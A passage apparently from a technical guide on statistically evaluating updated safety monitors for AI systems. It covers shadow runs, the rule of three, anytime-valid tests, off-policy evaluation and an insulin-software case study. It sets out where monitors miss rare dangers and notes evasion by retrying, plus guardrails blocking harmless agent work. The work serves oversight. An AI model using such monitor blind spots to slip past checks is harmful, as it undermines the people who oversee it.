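If the 500 and 600 flags had come from two separate samples of a million exchanges, *z* would be only about 3. Separate samples would need to be nearly eight times as large to match the *z* from running both settings on the same traffic. Sharing traffic helps less when the two settings agree less often. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of test questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

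The same theory gives the length of run needed. Let *b* be the number of exchanges a day that only the candidate flags, and *c* the number that only the incumbent flags. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, Kotawala's formula reduces to approximately

days needed = 7.85 × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

The table applies it to the reviewers' figures from the worked example. The last row assumes a danger a thousand times rarer.

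| What the team compares | Only the candidate flags, per day | Only the incumbent flags, per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 120 | 20 | 2.6 hours |
| False alarms | 90 | 15 | 3.5 hours |
| Dangerous exchanges caught | 30 | 5 | 11 hours |
| Catches of a danger 1,000 times rarer | 0.03 | 0.005 | 440 days |

Every row needs about 15 disagreements, because the split is six to one throughout. The waiting time depends on how often they turn up.

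A more even split takes many more cases. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on whether to keep an updated model or revert to the old one, calculates that detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes thousands of labelled cases. With 600 cases, the smallest detectable difference was between 1.7 and 3.4 points, even at a lenient 16% risk of a false positive. The exact figure depended on how often the two models disagreed about a case, so a shadow log should include that rate, which was not recorded in the experiments.

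These calculations treat exchanges as independent, but often they are not. If one automated campaign sends the same prompt 60 times, the resulting 60 of the 120 disagreements may provide little more evidence than a single disagreement. Kotawala found a similar effect among ten leading models on a large benchmark. The benchmark was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs of models when its questions were treated as independent, and six when the analysis accounted for questions being grouped by subject. A monitoring team can reduce the problem by counting users or campaigns instead of exchanges.

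### The rule of three

A different calculation applies when the dry run finds no failures at all. Suppose a failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of a clean result would be below 5%, so 3/*n* is an upper limit with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for *n* above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.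 A surgeon with 300 operations and no complications may still have a true complication rate of 1%.

The limit is often higher than people expect. Wu's monitor, which checks one set of records a day, raised no flags in 26 days of shadow running. The exact calculation is better than the rule for so few trials, and it gives an upper limit of about 11%, so a monitor that flagged one day in ten could have produced the same result.

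Only dangerous exchanges count as trials when testers estimate a monitor's miss rate. A million exchanges without a known miss is weak evidence if only one in a million is dangerous, because a monitor that catches nothing would miss only about one. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, testers need about 300 dangerous exchanges with no misses, which would take about 300 days at a million exchanges a day.

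| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous cases needed, with none missed | Time at one dangerous case a day | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 10 months | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8 years | 1 month |

A single miss raises the requirement for the 1% limit from 300 cases to about 475.

Even 300 days is optimistic, because it assumes that someone identifies every dangerous exchange, including any the monitor passed. If the testers learn only of exchanges the monitor flagged, they will always find that it caught 100% of the known cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. A shadow run can cover millions of exchanges and still involve a very poor search for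 dangerous ones.

Few settings stay in force for 300 days anyway. Anthropic, for example, changed Fable 5's safeguards twice in about two months. Teams can get results sooner by planting dangerous cases in the traffic, though these may not resemble what real attackers send.

Some failures are so rare that they probably won't occur during the test. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, the chance that a sample of one million contains at least one is

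1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a behaviour occurs once in ten million conversations, a dry run needs about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Williams and colleagues use the same rate to explain what replaying past conversations can miss. Before checking GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, they considered about 0.003% the lowest detectable rate, which is the upper limit the rule of three gives after 100,000 clean replies. At a million exchanges a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 30 times daily.

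### What both settings miss

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a procedure for approving updated classifiers in which reviewers label only inputs on which the old and new versions disagree. The two versions' error rates cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, so if that share is below the team's tolerance, the update passes without any labelling. Otherwise, reviewers label a sample of the disagreements. In tests on replayed data, this took a median of 327 labels, against 2,906 when reviewers labelled a random sample of all inputs.

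Approving an update without labels is risky for a monitor that detects rare dangers. The two settings in the worked example disagree on 0.014% of exchanges, so a tolerance of 0.1% would approve the candidate without anyone reading those exchanges. But if one exchange in a million is dangerous, a candidate could miss every dangerous exchange while adding only 0.0001 percentage points to the overall error rate. One remedy is to weight misses far more heavily than false alarms. In Balachandran's method, this lowers the permitted disagreement proportionally.

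Reading the disagreements also leaves the absolute miss rate unknown. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two screening tests and biopsy only the people who test positive on at least one. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) shows that such a study can estimate how many more cases one test finds than the other, but can't directly estimate what share of all cases either test finds.

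To see why, suppose reviewers also read the 480 exchanges that both settings flag and find 200 of them dangerous. The incumbent has then caught 205 dangerous exchanges and the candidate 230. The number that both settings missed could be anything:

| Dangerous exchanges missed by both | Share caught by the incumbent | Share caught by the candidate | Candidate's catches relative to the incumbent's |
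|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 98% | 1.12 times |
| 1,000 | 17% | 19% | 1.12 times |

The reviewed cases fit both rows equally well. Chock and colleagues suggest describing the tradeoff as the ratio of extra false positives to extra true positives. Here the candidate adds 75 false positives and 25 true positives, a ratio of three to one. That ratio holds only for traffic with a similar share of dangerous exchanges, and it would rise if attacks became rarer.

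Reviewers can estimate shared misses directly by reading a random sample of the exchanges that both settings passed. If they read 3,000 and find nothing dangerous, then by the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 could still be dangerous. That is about 1,000 a day, so the lower row of the table remains possible. Two people reading 140 exchanges a day between them would need about three weeks to read this sample. Lowering the upper bound to ten a day would require 300,000 exchanges, which would take them almost six years.

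The method biologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen can greatly underestimate how many cases two settings of one classifier both miss. The method assumes two independent searches. If they find 200 cases in common, and one finds 30 more while the other finds 5 more, the estimated number missed by both is 30 × 5 / 200, or less than one. Two settings of one classifier aren't independent, because they tend to overlook the same things, such as an attack in a style absent from the training data.

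### Reading suspicious cases more often

A random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time on exchanges that nobody would suspect. Reviewers can instead read suspicious exchanges at a higher rate and correct for this when they estimate the total. Suppose 10,000 of the passed exchanges have scores just below the threshold, and reviewers read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the 989,380 others. If they find four dangerous exchanges among the near-threshold ones, they can estimate that there are 40 in that group, because they read one in ten. A random sample of 2,000 from all the passed exchanges would probably have contained none of those 40.

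Pinterest uses a finer version of this method to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), an item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from existing safety models. Pinterest then weights each selected item by the inverse of its selection probability. Using the risk score multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 for three kinds of violation.

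Every item must have some chance of selection, or violations that the risk score misses would never enter the estimate. Pinterest's formula includes a small constant for this purpose. Favoring high scores too heavily also makes the estimate less precise, because a violation found among low-scoring items then represents a huge number of others. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, while raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as it was with moderate use.

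This limits how much the method helps find attacks that both settings miss. In the example above, even if a sample of 1,000 low-scoring exchanges contains nothing dangerous, there could still be almost 3,000 dangerous ones a day. If both settings miss an attack because the classifier gives it a very low score, sampling by that score will rarely select it. Sampling by a separate model's score may help if that model misses different attacks.

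Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, which makes large ones affordable. But errors by the labeller matter more as the thing being counted gets rarer. If a labeller catches a share *r* of violations and wrongly marks a share *f* of harmless items, then

measured share = *r* × true share + *f* × (1 − true share)

Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller's false-positive rate, *f*, is also 0.1%, about half of the reported violations are false. For a danger that occurs in one item in a million, the same labeller would produce about 1,000 false reports for each real case. Correcting the measured share for false positives removes the bias only if the team knows *f* very precisely. By the rule of three, showing that *f* is below one in a million takes three million harmless examples without an error. An AI labeller can still shorten the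 list that people have to read, but its raw count would be meaningless for dangers that rare.

### Subgroups and seasons

A clean overall result can hide a weakness in one language, region or type of request. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If a monitor catches all 300 dangerous exchanges in a run, but only 30 of them are in Spanish, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1% overall and 10% in Spanish. A subgroup with a hundredth of the dangerous traffic needs a run 100 times as long to reach the same limit as the overall result.

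Pinterest stores the breakdown of views for every item it selects, so analysts can split one day's sample by country, part of the site or age of content without drawing a new sample for each subgroup. However, checking more subgroups makes a false positive more likely. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% risk of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The team should therefore choose the important subgroups in advance and use a stricter threshold for each, or treat an unexpected difference as a reason to collect more data.

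Traffic also changes with the calendar, so a larger volume doesn't make up for a short run. Ten million exchanges from one Monday contain no weekend traffic, and a July run of a homework assistant contains little from exam season. Williams and colleagues list seasons, world events and new connected tools among the things that can make past conversations a poor guide. Even a shadow run compares two settings only on the kinds of traffic that occurred during it.

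Pinterest smooths its daily estimates with a seven-day average. If the daily errors were independent, this would reduce the noise by a factor of √7, about 2.6. Dobi and colleagues treat that as a best case, because changes in topics and in the labeller's behaviour can affect several days in a row. They also find that these changes often move the daily figures more than sampling error does. When that happens, labelling more items doesn't help.

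### Stopping at the first good result

Shadow logs fill up continuously, so a team may check them every morning and approve the candidate as soon as the difference looks statistically significant. This gives luck many chances to produce a good result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows how quickly the risk grows when two treatments are equally good and researchers test at the 5% level each time they look:

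| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

With unlimited looks, the chance approaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, also notes.

The rule of three is unreliable if testers restart the count after each miss. A monitor that misses 1% of dangerous cases has about a 5% chance of catching all of the first 300. If the team keeps restarting without changing anything, it will eventually get a clean run of 300. After a real repair, the team has to restart from zero because the repaired monitor is a different candidate.

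One solution is to fix the length of the run in advance and look at the results once, at the end. Another is to use an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error rate however often the team looks and whenever it stops. Many of these tests work like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets only on dangerous exchanges that one setting catches and the other misses. Each time, the gambler stakes half of their current money on the candidate having made the catch. The money is multiplied by 1.5 if it did and by 0.5 if the incumbent did. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the average multiplier is at most 1, and the gambler cannot expect to profit under any stopping rule.

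A result called Ville's inequality limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use it to check whether a robot's learned safety condition still holds while the robot is running. If *M* is the gambler's money and α is the acceptable error rate, then

P(*M* ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a 5% error rate, the threshold is 20 units, because a fair game can't raise the gamblers' average above the one unit each started with. If more than one gambler in 20 reached 20 units and stopped there, those winners alone would bring the average above one unit.

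In the worked example, the candidate alone catches 30 dangerous exchanges a day and the incumbent alone catches 5. After a day, the gambler has 1.5³⁰ × 0.5⁵, or about 6,000 units. The total would typically pass 20 units after about a dozen such exchanges, roughly eight hours into the run. The team can check the total after every exchange, as long as it sets each stake before seeing the result.

A simpler method divides the permitted error, δ, among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work, gives the *n*th look an error rate of 6δ/(π²*n*²). These rates never add up to more than δ, however many looks there are. If δ is 5%, the first look gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, so late looks need very strong evidence.

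This flexibility usually requires more evidence. Kotawala found that an anytime-valid test roughly doubled the evidence needed to separate two models. But the test does protect against false positives. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no true effect and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid version kept the rate below 5%.

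Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the betting method to decide when to stop testing. They estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. To test whether this chance is below 10%, for example, a bet might multiply the gambler's money by 1.1 after a session with nothing new and by 0.1 after one with a new kind of failure. Starting from one unit, the gambler reaches 20 after 32 sessions with nothing new, close to the 30 sessions that the rule of three requires.

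Early sessions usually reveal many new failures, which would ruin this gambler. Li and colleagues therefore split the starting money in advance among gamblers who begin at different sessions. This gives testers the benefit of a late start without letting them choose the starting point after seeing the results, which would be another way of restarting the count.

The method was tested on sessions drawn from about 5,000 records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. Getting the limit below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions when every label was correct. With an AI labeller and random checks against correct labels, it took 8,943 sessions, but only 896 labels had to be checked. Every real failure had to have some chance of being checked, for the same reason that Pinterest keeps every item in its sampling pool.

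A team could use this method in a shadow run to decide when new kinds of false alarm, like the star-rating error in Wu's monitor, have become rare enough. It is less useful for deciding whether the monitor is safe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not account for how much harm a failure does, and that no amount of sampling can cap the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could be arbitrarily harmful.

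## What changes once the new setting starts to act?

No matter how long a dry run lasts or how much traffic it covers, its records contain no outcomes for anything the current setting blocked. The recorded inputs also come from people and machines responding to the current setting's decisions, not the new one's.

### Blocked cases have no outcome

In the worked example, the candidate flags 120 exchanges a day that the incumbent allows, and it passes 20 that the incumbent blocks. The log holds the 120 in full, and perhaps what followed, so a team can check whether the stricter verdict would have prevented any harm. The other 20 are incomplete because the incumbent cut them short. The reviewers still found five dangerous ones among them, which is possible when the request alone reveals the danger. They would have much less evidence if the danger lay in the reply, which the user never received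 and the model may never have written.

Fraud monitors have a harder version of this problem, because often only a later complaint from the cardholder shows that a payment was fraudulent, and a blocked payment produces no complaint. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about the payments company Stripe, describes a fraud model that did much worse when engineers retrained it a year later on the same amount of data. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model's blocking, which had kept the outcomes of suspicious payments out of the new data, though fraudsters also adapt.

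Medical researchers call this verification bias. A study's estimate of a test's accuracy is biased if only some patients, not chosen at random, get a definitive diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical research back to 1983 and the machine-learning version, known as selective labels, to 2017.

Retraining on the accepted cases alone can produce a badly wrong model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, restated here in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to one group and the rest to another, and the lender's first model accepts only the smaller group. The model has a single weight, and a higher weight favours the smaller group more. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, retraining would push the weight to zero and the lender would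 accept everybody. But the lender sees repayments only from the smaller group, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The model then assigns the other 90% the highest chance of default it can.

### Weighting the cases that got through

If the incumbent occasionally lets through a case it would normally block, that case can stand in for similar ones. Off-policy evaluation uses this idea to estimate how one decision rule would perform from data collected under another. For each logged case, let *x* be the input, *a* the action taken (allow or block) and *h* the harm that followed. Let *p*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the incumbent takes that action on that input, and *q*(*a* | *x*) the probability that the candidate does. The inverse-probability estimator, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, write in terms of reward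 instead of harm, is

estimated harm per case = (1/*N*) × Σ *hᵢ* × *q*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *p*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

This is the weighting Pinterest uses for its samples, applied to decisions. If the incumbent allows a certain kind of case one time in 20 and the candidate would always allow it, each allowed case of that kind has a weight of 20.

Manapat illustrates the method with a million payments. The monitor blocks all but a random 5% of those with a fraud score above 50.

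| Fraud score | Payments | Let through | Fraudulent among those let through | Estimated fraud among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

The threshold therefore picks out about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the weights, it would seem to pick out only 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%. The same log can be used to evaluate any number of candidate thresholds, including looser ones. If 300 of the 5,000 payments scored between 50 and 60, and 60 of those were fraudulent, then raising the threshold to 60 would release about 6,000 more payments, 1,200 of them fraudulent.

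Most monitors have a fixed threshold and let nothing through at random, so *p* is always 0 or 1. Here is what the estimator does with a day's log from the worked example:

| Exchanges | Incumbent | Candidate | Weight | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999,380 | Allows | Allows | 1/1 = 1 | Keeps the harm on record |
| 480 | Blocks | Blocks | 1/1 = 1 | Adds nothing, since blocking prevented the harm |
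| 120 | Allows | Blocks | 0/1 = 0 | Removes harm that the candidate would prevent |
| 20 | Blocks | Allows | 0/1 = 0 | Counts the harm of releasing them as zero |

The first three rows are right, at least if a blocked user gives up. The last is wrong because the log has no case in which the incumbent allowed one of the 20, so there is no such case to weight. Douglas and colleagues state the general condition, called overlap, that the old rule must sometimes take every action the new rule might take. Where it doesn't, the estimate omits whatever those actions would have caused, which here is the five dangerous exchanges.

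*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure in a system that ranks products or videos. If the old system always shows one ordering and the new one would show it 10% of the time, the estimator counts the other 90% as earning nothing. A shop that underestimates revenue this way may reject a good change. When the estimated quantity is harm, the same error makes a looser setting look safer than it is.

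Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) studies shops that see only their sales, and so never learn how many more customers would have bought an item that sold out. It finds that the worst-case loss stops falling after a few tens of observations, while a small amount of deliberate overstocking reduces it greatly.

Without randomisation, a team can still calculate bounds. *DOLCE* (2025) describes this approach for cases where overlap fails. The 20 released exchanges can add anywhere from 0 to 20 misses a day. That range may be narrow enough to approve a small change, but bounds would be little use for a candidate that released 20,000. A team can also look at cases just below the incumbent's threshold, which the incumbent allowed, because they probably resemble those just above it. This evidence supports a small move of the threshold much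 better than a large one.

### Letting some cases through on purpose

Letting through a uniform 5% of cases above the threshold needlessly lets through many that are almost certainly dangerous. Manapat recommends letting through many payments just above the threshold, fewer as the score rises, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the top. Verdicts near the threshold are the most uncertain and the most likely to change under a new setting.

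Very small probabilities make the estimates erratic. Stripe's 90-day estimates jumped whenever a payment with a very high weight, such as 10,000, entered or left the window. Repeated attempts on one card aren't independent, so Manapat advises making one random choice for each checkout session, to allow or block everything in it.

Statisticians use a similar method, the tie-breaker design, which replaces a single threshold *t* with two, *t* − Δ and *t* + Δ. Everyone above the upper threshold gets the treatment, nobody below the lower one does, and a lottery decides for those in between. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) reports that, in a simple model, the benefit lost through random assignment grows with Δ². A wider band includes more people, and those near its edges lose more from a wrong decision. Halving the band therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter, but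 it also narrows the range of settings that can be evaluated from the data.

The financial cost can be modest. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, choosing 8% of actions at random lowered the expected score by about 0.5%. Manapat imagines a risk team allowing $10,000 of fraud a month for measurement.

Neither figure is enough to decide whether randomising is acceptable. The people harmed are often not the people who benefit, and usually nobody has asked for their consent. A merchant may lose goods because randomising let through a payment that the monitor had correctly identified as fraud. If a monitor guards against instructions for biological weapons, a single release could do more harm than better calibration would prevent, and no one could undo it. Randomising is suitable where the possible harms are small and people can recover from them and be compensated.

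Sometimes a milder action gives part of the information. In *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) suggest that a bank offer small loans to applicants it would otherwise reject, and set a floor below which it never experiments. The evidence is weaker, since someone who repays a small loan may default on a large one, and the bank learns more slowly. A chatbot company, unlike a bank, can have the model write the reply that the incumbent would have prevented, withhold it from the user and show it to reviewers. The reviewers still won't know what the user would have done with the reply.

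### When a verdict changes the next input

The second gap would remain even with perfect information about the blocked cases. How much it matters depends on what the monitor does after a flag. According to *SafeMCP* (2026), replaying old runs is a fair test of an AI agent monitor that can only end a task, because the run up to the stop would have been the same. If the monitor makes the agent try again or removes some of its tools, the rest of the run changes, and the test has to include a live agent. Ray (2026) reaches the same conclusion more formally in *What Can Be Enforced?*, arguing that once blocking affects what an agent proposes next, records made without blocking may not determine the tradeoff between misses and false blocks.

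Ending a task is a clean case only if nothing follows it. A person whose session ends can open another.

A monitor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested a monitor that checked each action a web-browsing agent proposed, blocked suspected policy violations and made the agent try again. The monitor blocked 72% of the violating proposals, but the share of tasks the agent finished without breaking policy rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%, because the agent still had to come up with a correct action after each block.

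Research on self-driving cars provides the most evidence on how open-loop and closed-loop results compare. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between scores from a four-second open-loop test on recorded scenes and scores from closed-loop simulated drives lasting minutes. The shorter open-loop test is therefore useful for ranking systems, but small errors can accumulate over a long drive. A car that hesitates slightly falls barely behind in four seconds, but later misses a green light and falls further behind.

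Closed-loop results have weaknesses too. The same system's score varied by about five points between random seeds. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also reports improvements that turned into losses after a change in how the simulator converted a planned path into motion. A simulated gain may therefore depend on a detail of the simulator that the real system doesn't share.

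### Fixing a fault that users have adapted to

The people around a system adapt to its faults as well as its decisions. A 2026 study of Trio, an open-source automated insulin delivery system, examines how this affects software updates. Trio reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets how much insulin a pump delivers. It acts all the time instead of flagging danger, which makes it a controller, but its developers face the same problem as a team changing a monitor.

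Suppose a fault makes the system give too little insulin. A user sees high readings and adjusts the sensitivity setting until the doses are about right. If a developer then corrects the fault, the setting still compensates for it, and the user gets too much insulin even though the correction itself is right. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mutual adjustment co-adaptation.

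They met the problem while translating Trio's dosing algorithm from one programming language, JavaScript, to another, Swift. The work exposed many faults, which they sorted by the kind of calculation involved:

- **Factual.** Some calculations have a right answer, such as how much insulin is still active in the body. The team corrected these at once.
- **Heuristic.** Others are estimates with no single right answer, such as a person's current sensitivity to insulin. The team kept almost all of the old behaviour, including known faults, so that any correction could come later and gradually. A sudden change in the sensitivity ratio from 1.0 to 0.5 would double the dose.
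- **Computational.** Some differences came only from rounding. The team used exact arithmetic except where it was too slow.

The first rule is risky, because users may have compensated for factual faults too. Screven and colleagues argue that such compensation is fragile and that nobody can reason about an algorithm that uses false facts.

From March to December 2025, both versions ran on the same inputs for eight Trio users, but only the JavaScript version controlled the pumps. The shadow run covered 736,480 invocations, each a single execution of one of the algorithm's four main parts.

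| Part | What it works out | Invocations | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| iob | Insulin still active in the body | 328,146 | 1,420 (0.43%) |
| autosens | Current sensitivity to insulin | 29,527 | 360 (1.22%) |
| determineBasal | The dose | 184,765 | 134 (0.07%) |
| meal | Absorption of carbohydrates | 194,042 | 17 (0.01%) |

In 95 of the 1,420 iob mismatches, one version put active insulin above its normal background level and the other put it below. These were 0.03% of iob invocations, but they matter because a negative (below-background) value can lead the system to add insulin, potentially too much. Four autosens mismatches changed a user's classification between resistant and sensitive.

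A single fault, which dropped some pump events from the record, accounted for 99.7% of the iob differences, so the 1,420 mismatches are closer to repeated sightings of one problem than to separate findings. The number of users limits what the test can detect more than the number of invocations does. If a problem affected one user in four, there would be a 10% chance that none of the eight users had it.

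The shadow run also restarted the comparison at every step, because the Swift version always received a history produced by the JavaScript version's doses. So it could not show whether a small difference would fade or grow. Screven and colleagues used two kinds of closed-loop test to find out.

The first used 30 simulated patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. To imitate co-adaptation, the team ran the old algorithm for 14 simulated days and adjusted the insulin sensitivity of patients who spent more than 4% of the time with low glucose. No adjustment brought two of the children within that limit. The team then froze the settings and gave both versions the same meals and sensor noise. Glucose was in the target range 84.9% of the time with both versions. On the Glycemia Risk Index, which scores the danger from high and low glucose, the Swift version averaged 23.5 and the JavaScript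 version 23.9.

This is a sensible way to test a fix against settings tuned to the fault, and few teams do it. But the test imitated users' adjustments only roughly. It changed one setting, and only for patients with too many lows, whereas real users change several settings for their own reasons. The simulated days also didn't trigger all the faults that the team had corrected.

The second test started from real mismatches. The team took the 100 largest from iob and the 100 largest from autosens, loaded each into a simulator and let both versions run for 24 hours, the furthest back that Trio looks. To make the inputs realistic, it worked out from users' records how much glucose had come from everything except insulin:

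added glucose = change in glucose + active insulin × insulin sensitivity

The resulting trace includes the effects of meals, exercise, stress and sensor noise without modelling any of them. Each mismatch was tested with 20 of these traces. Both versions received the same trace each time, so errors in it affected both equally.

Screven and colleagues set their criterion for "clinical equivalence" in advance. At least 99% of paired glucose values had to fall in zones A and B of the Parkes error grid, a chart that sorts differences between two readings by clinical risk. In the simulated-patient test, the risk index also had to differ by no more than 10 points, a margin for which they found no precedent. The new version met both conditions.

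The 99% rule pools all the pairs, so the 1% it allows outside the low-risk zones can be concentrated in a few days. Spread evenly, that 1% would be about 14 minutes a day and would matter little. The iob replays produced 558,144 pairs, equal to 1,938 simulated days of five-minute readings, so a version could pass with 19 whole days outside the low-risk zones. The study doesn't report any such days, but a criterion for rare harm should also limit the worst individual day.

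The size of a mismatch is a poor guide to its consequences, as one replay shows. An error in active insulin gave the two versions different sensitivity ratios, 1.35 and 1.21. A later calculation then differed by less than 1 mg/dL, which was enough to make the versions use different starting points for a forecast. The old version predicted a glucose level of 223 mg/dL and the new one 140 mg/dL, so the old version gave a larger dose for a meal that the body had almost finished absorbing. A monitor with a chain of thresholds can do the same, so reviewers who sort disagreements by size may miss the important ones.

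Screven and colleagues acknowledge that their replay can't predict how a body responds to severe low glucose, because it assumes that insulin acts linearly, and they don't claim that it covers catastrophic failures. The simulated patients don't fall ill or become dehydrated. The simulator is open-source and differs from the commercial one that US regulators accept. Equivalence means only that the new version behaves like one with an established record. The study didn't follow real users after a switch, so it doesn't show how often a correct fix harms someone.

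### A trial of co-adaptation

The best experimental evidence that co-adaptation matters comes from a randomised trial that Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia published in 2025. Users of automated insulin systems typically improve at first and then level off, with glucose in the target range 70% to 75% of the time. According to UVA Health's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins*, the researchers suspect that users adapt poorly to the system's behaviour.

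The trial enrolled 72 adults with type 1 diabetes. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)*, one group used their ordinary system for two weeks, added reports about their glucose for four weeks, then used the full programme for 16 weeks. The other group went through the phases in reverse order. The full programme suggested new pump settings every two weeks and gave each person a "digital twin", a simulation of their metabolism on which they could try out changes.

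Time in range rose from 72% to 77%, and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Digital Twin Technology Enhances Blood Sugar Control in Type 1 Diabetes* states that the glucose reports alone added no benefit and that the improvement lasted up to six weeks after the programme ended.

The lasting improvement suggests that users had learned something, but they may also have kept their better settings. The trial can't separate these explanations because the full programme combined suggested settings with the simulator. Participants also knew which phase they were in. The trial supports the Trio study's premise that results depend on the person and the machine together, but it didn't test the study's warning about fixes because nobody changed the dosing algorithm to correct a fault.

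Staff often form habits around a monitor's old setting. For example, they may have learned to ignore a type of flag that was usually wrong. If a candidate setting makes that flag reliable, they may still dismiss the first real warnings out of habit. A dry run would record those flags as successes even if staff would ignore them in practice. Introducing the new setting therefore includes telling staff what has changed, and a team can test whether they understood.

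### Reactions that no log contains

Some reactions begin only when the candidate does. One is that people try again. A shadow log includes the retries that followed the incumbent's blocks, but none of those that would follow the candidate's new ones. Suppose that each new block leads to 0.8 further attempts on average, and that the candidate flags half of them. Each flag then produces 0.4 more, and the 120 new flags a day become

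120 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 120 / (1 − 0.4) = 200

The shadow run forecast 600 flags a day, but retries would raise the live figure to about 680 even if every individual verdict matched the test. The retry rate here is invented. A team can estimate its own from what users did after the incumbent setting blocked them, though people newly blocked by the candidate setting may behave differently. Some retries will be deliberate evasion, which needs separate tests.

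Other users give up or get angry. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users escalated or left when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word. The wording of a refusal therefore affects the messages the monitor receives next, but a shadow run doesn't test that wording.

AI agents also react to refusals. In the simulations of *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a planning program read the reason for each refusal and revised its plan, for instance by trying the next destination. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. Other agents recover less well. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that in 55 of 300 runs, a coding agent with learned guardrails failed to complete harmless work that it could have done. A dry run would count a correct flag in such a run as a success and would not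 record the lost work.

The candidate can also change how much attention reviewers pay. In the worked example, the incumbent raises 500 flags a day, 205 of them on dangerous exchanges, and the candidate raises 600, 230 of them on dangerous exchanges. If people must confirm each flag before anything happens, the gain depends on how carefully they read. If the extra work makes them miss 11% of the dangerous exchanges they would otherwise have confirmed, the 230 falls to about 205 and the gain disappears. The people who read disagreements during a dry run are a poor guide to this, because their task is short and they know a decision depends on it.

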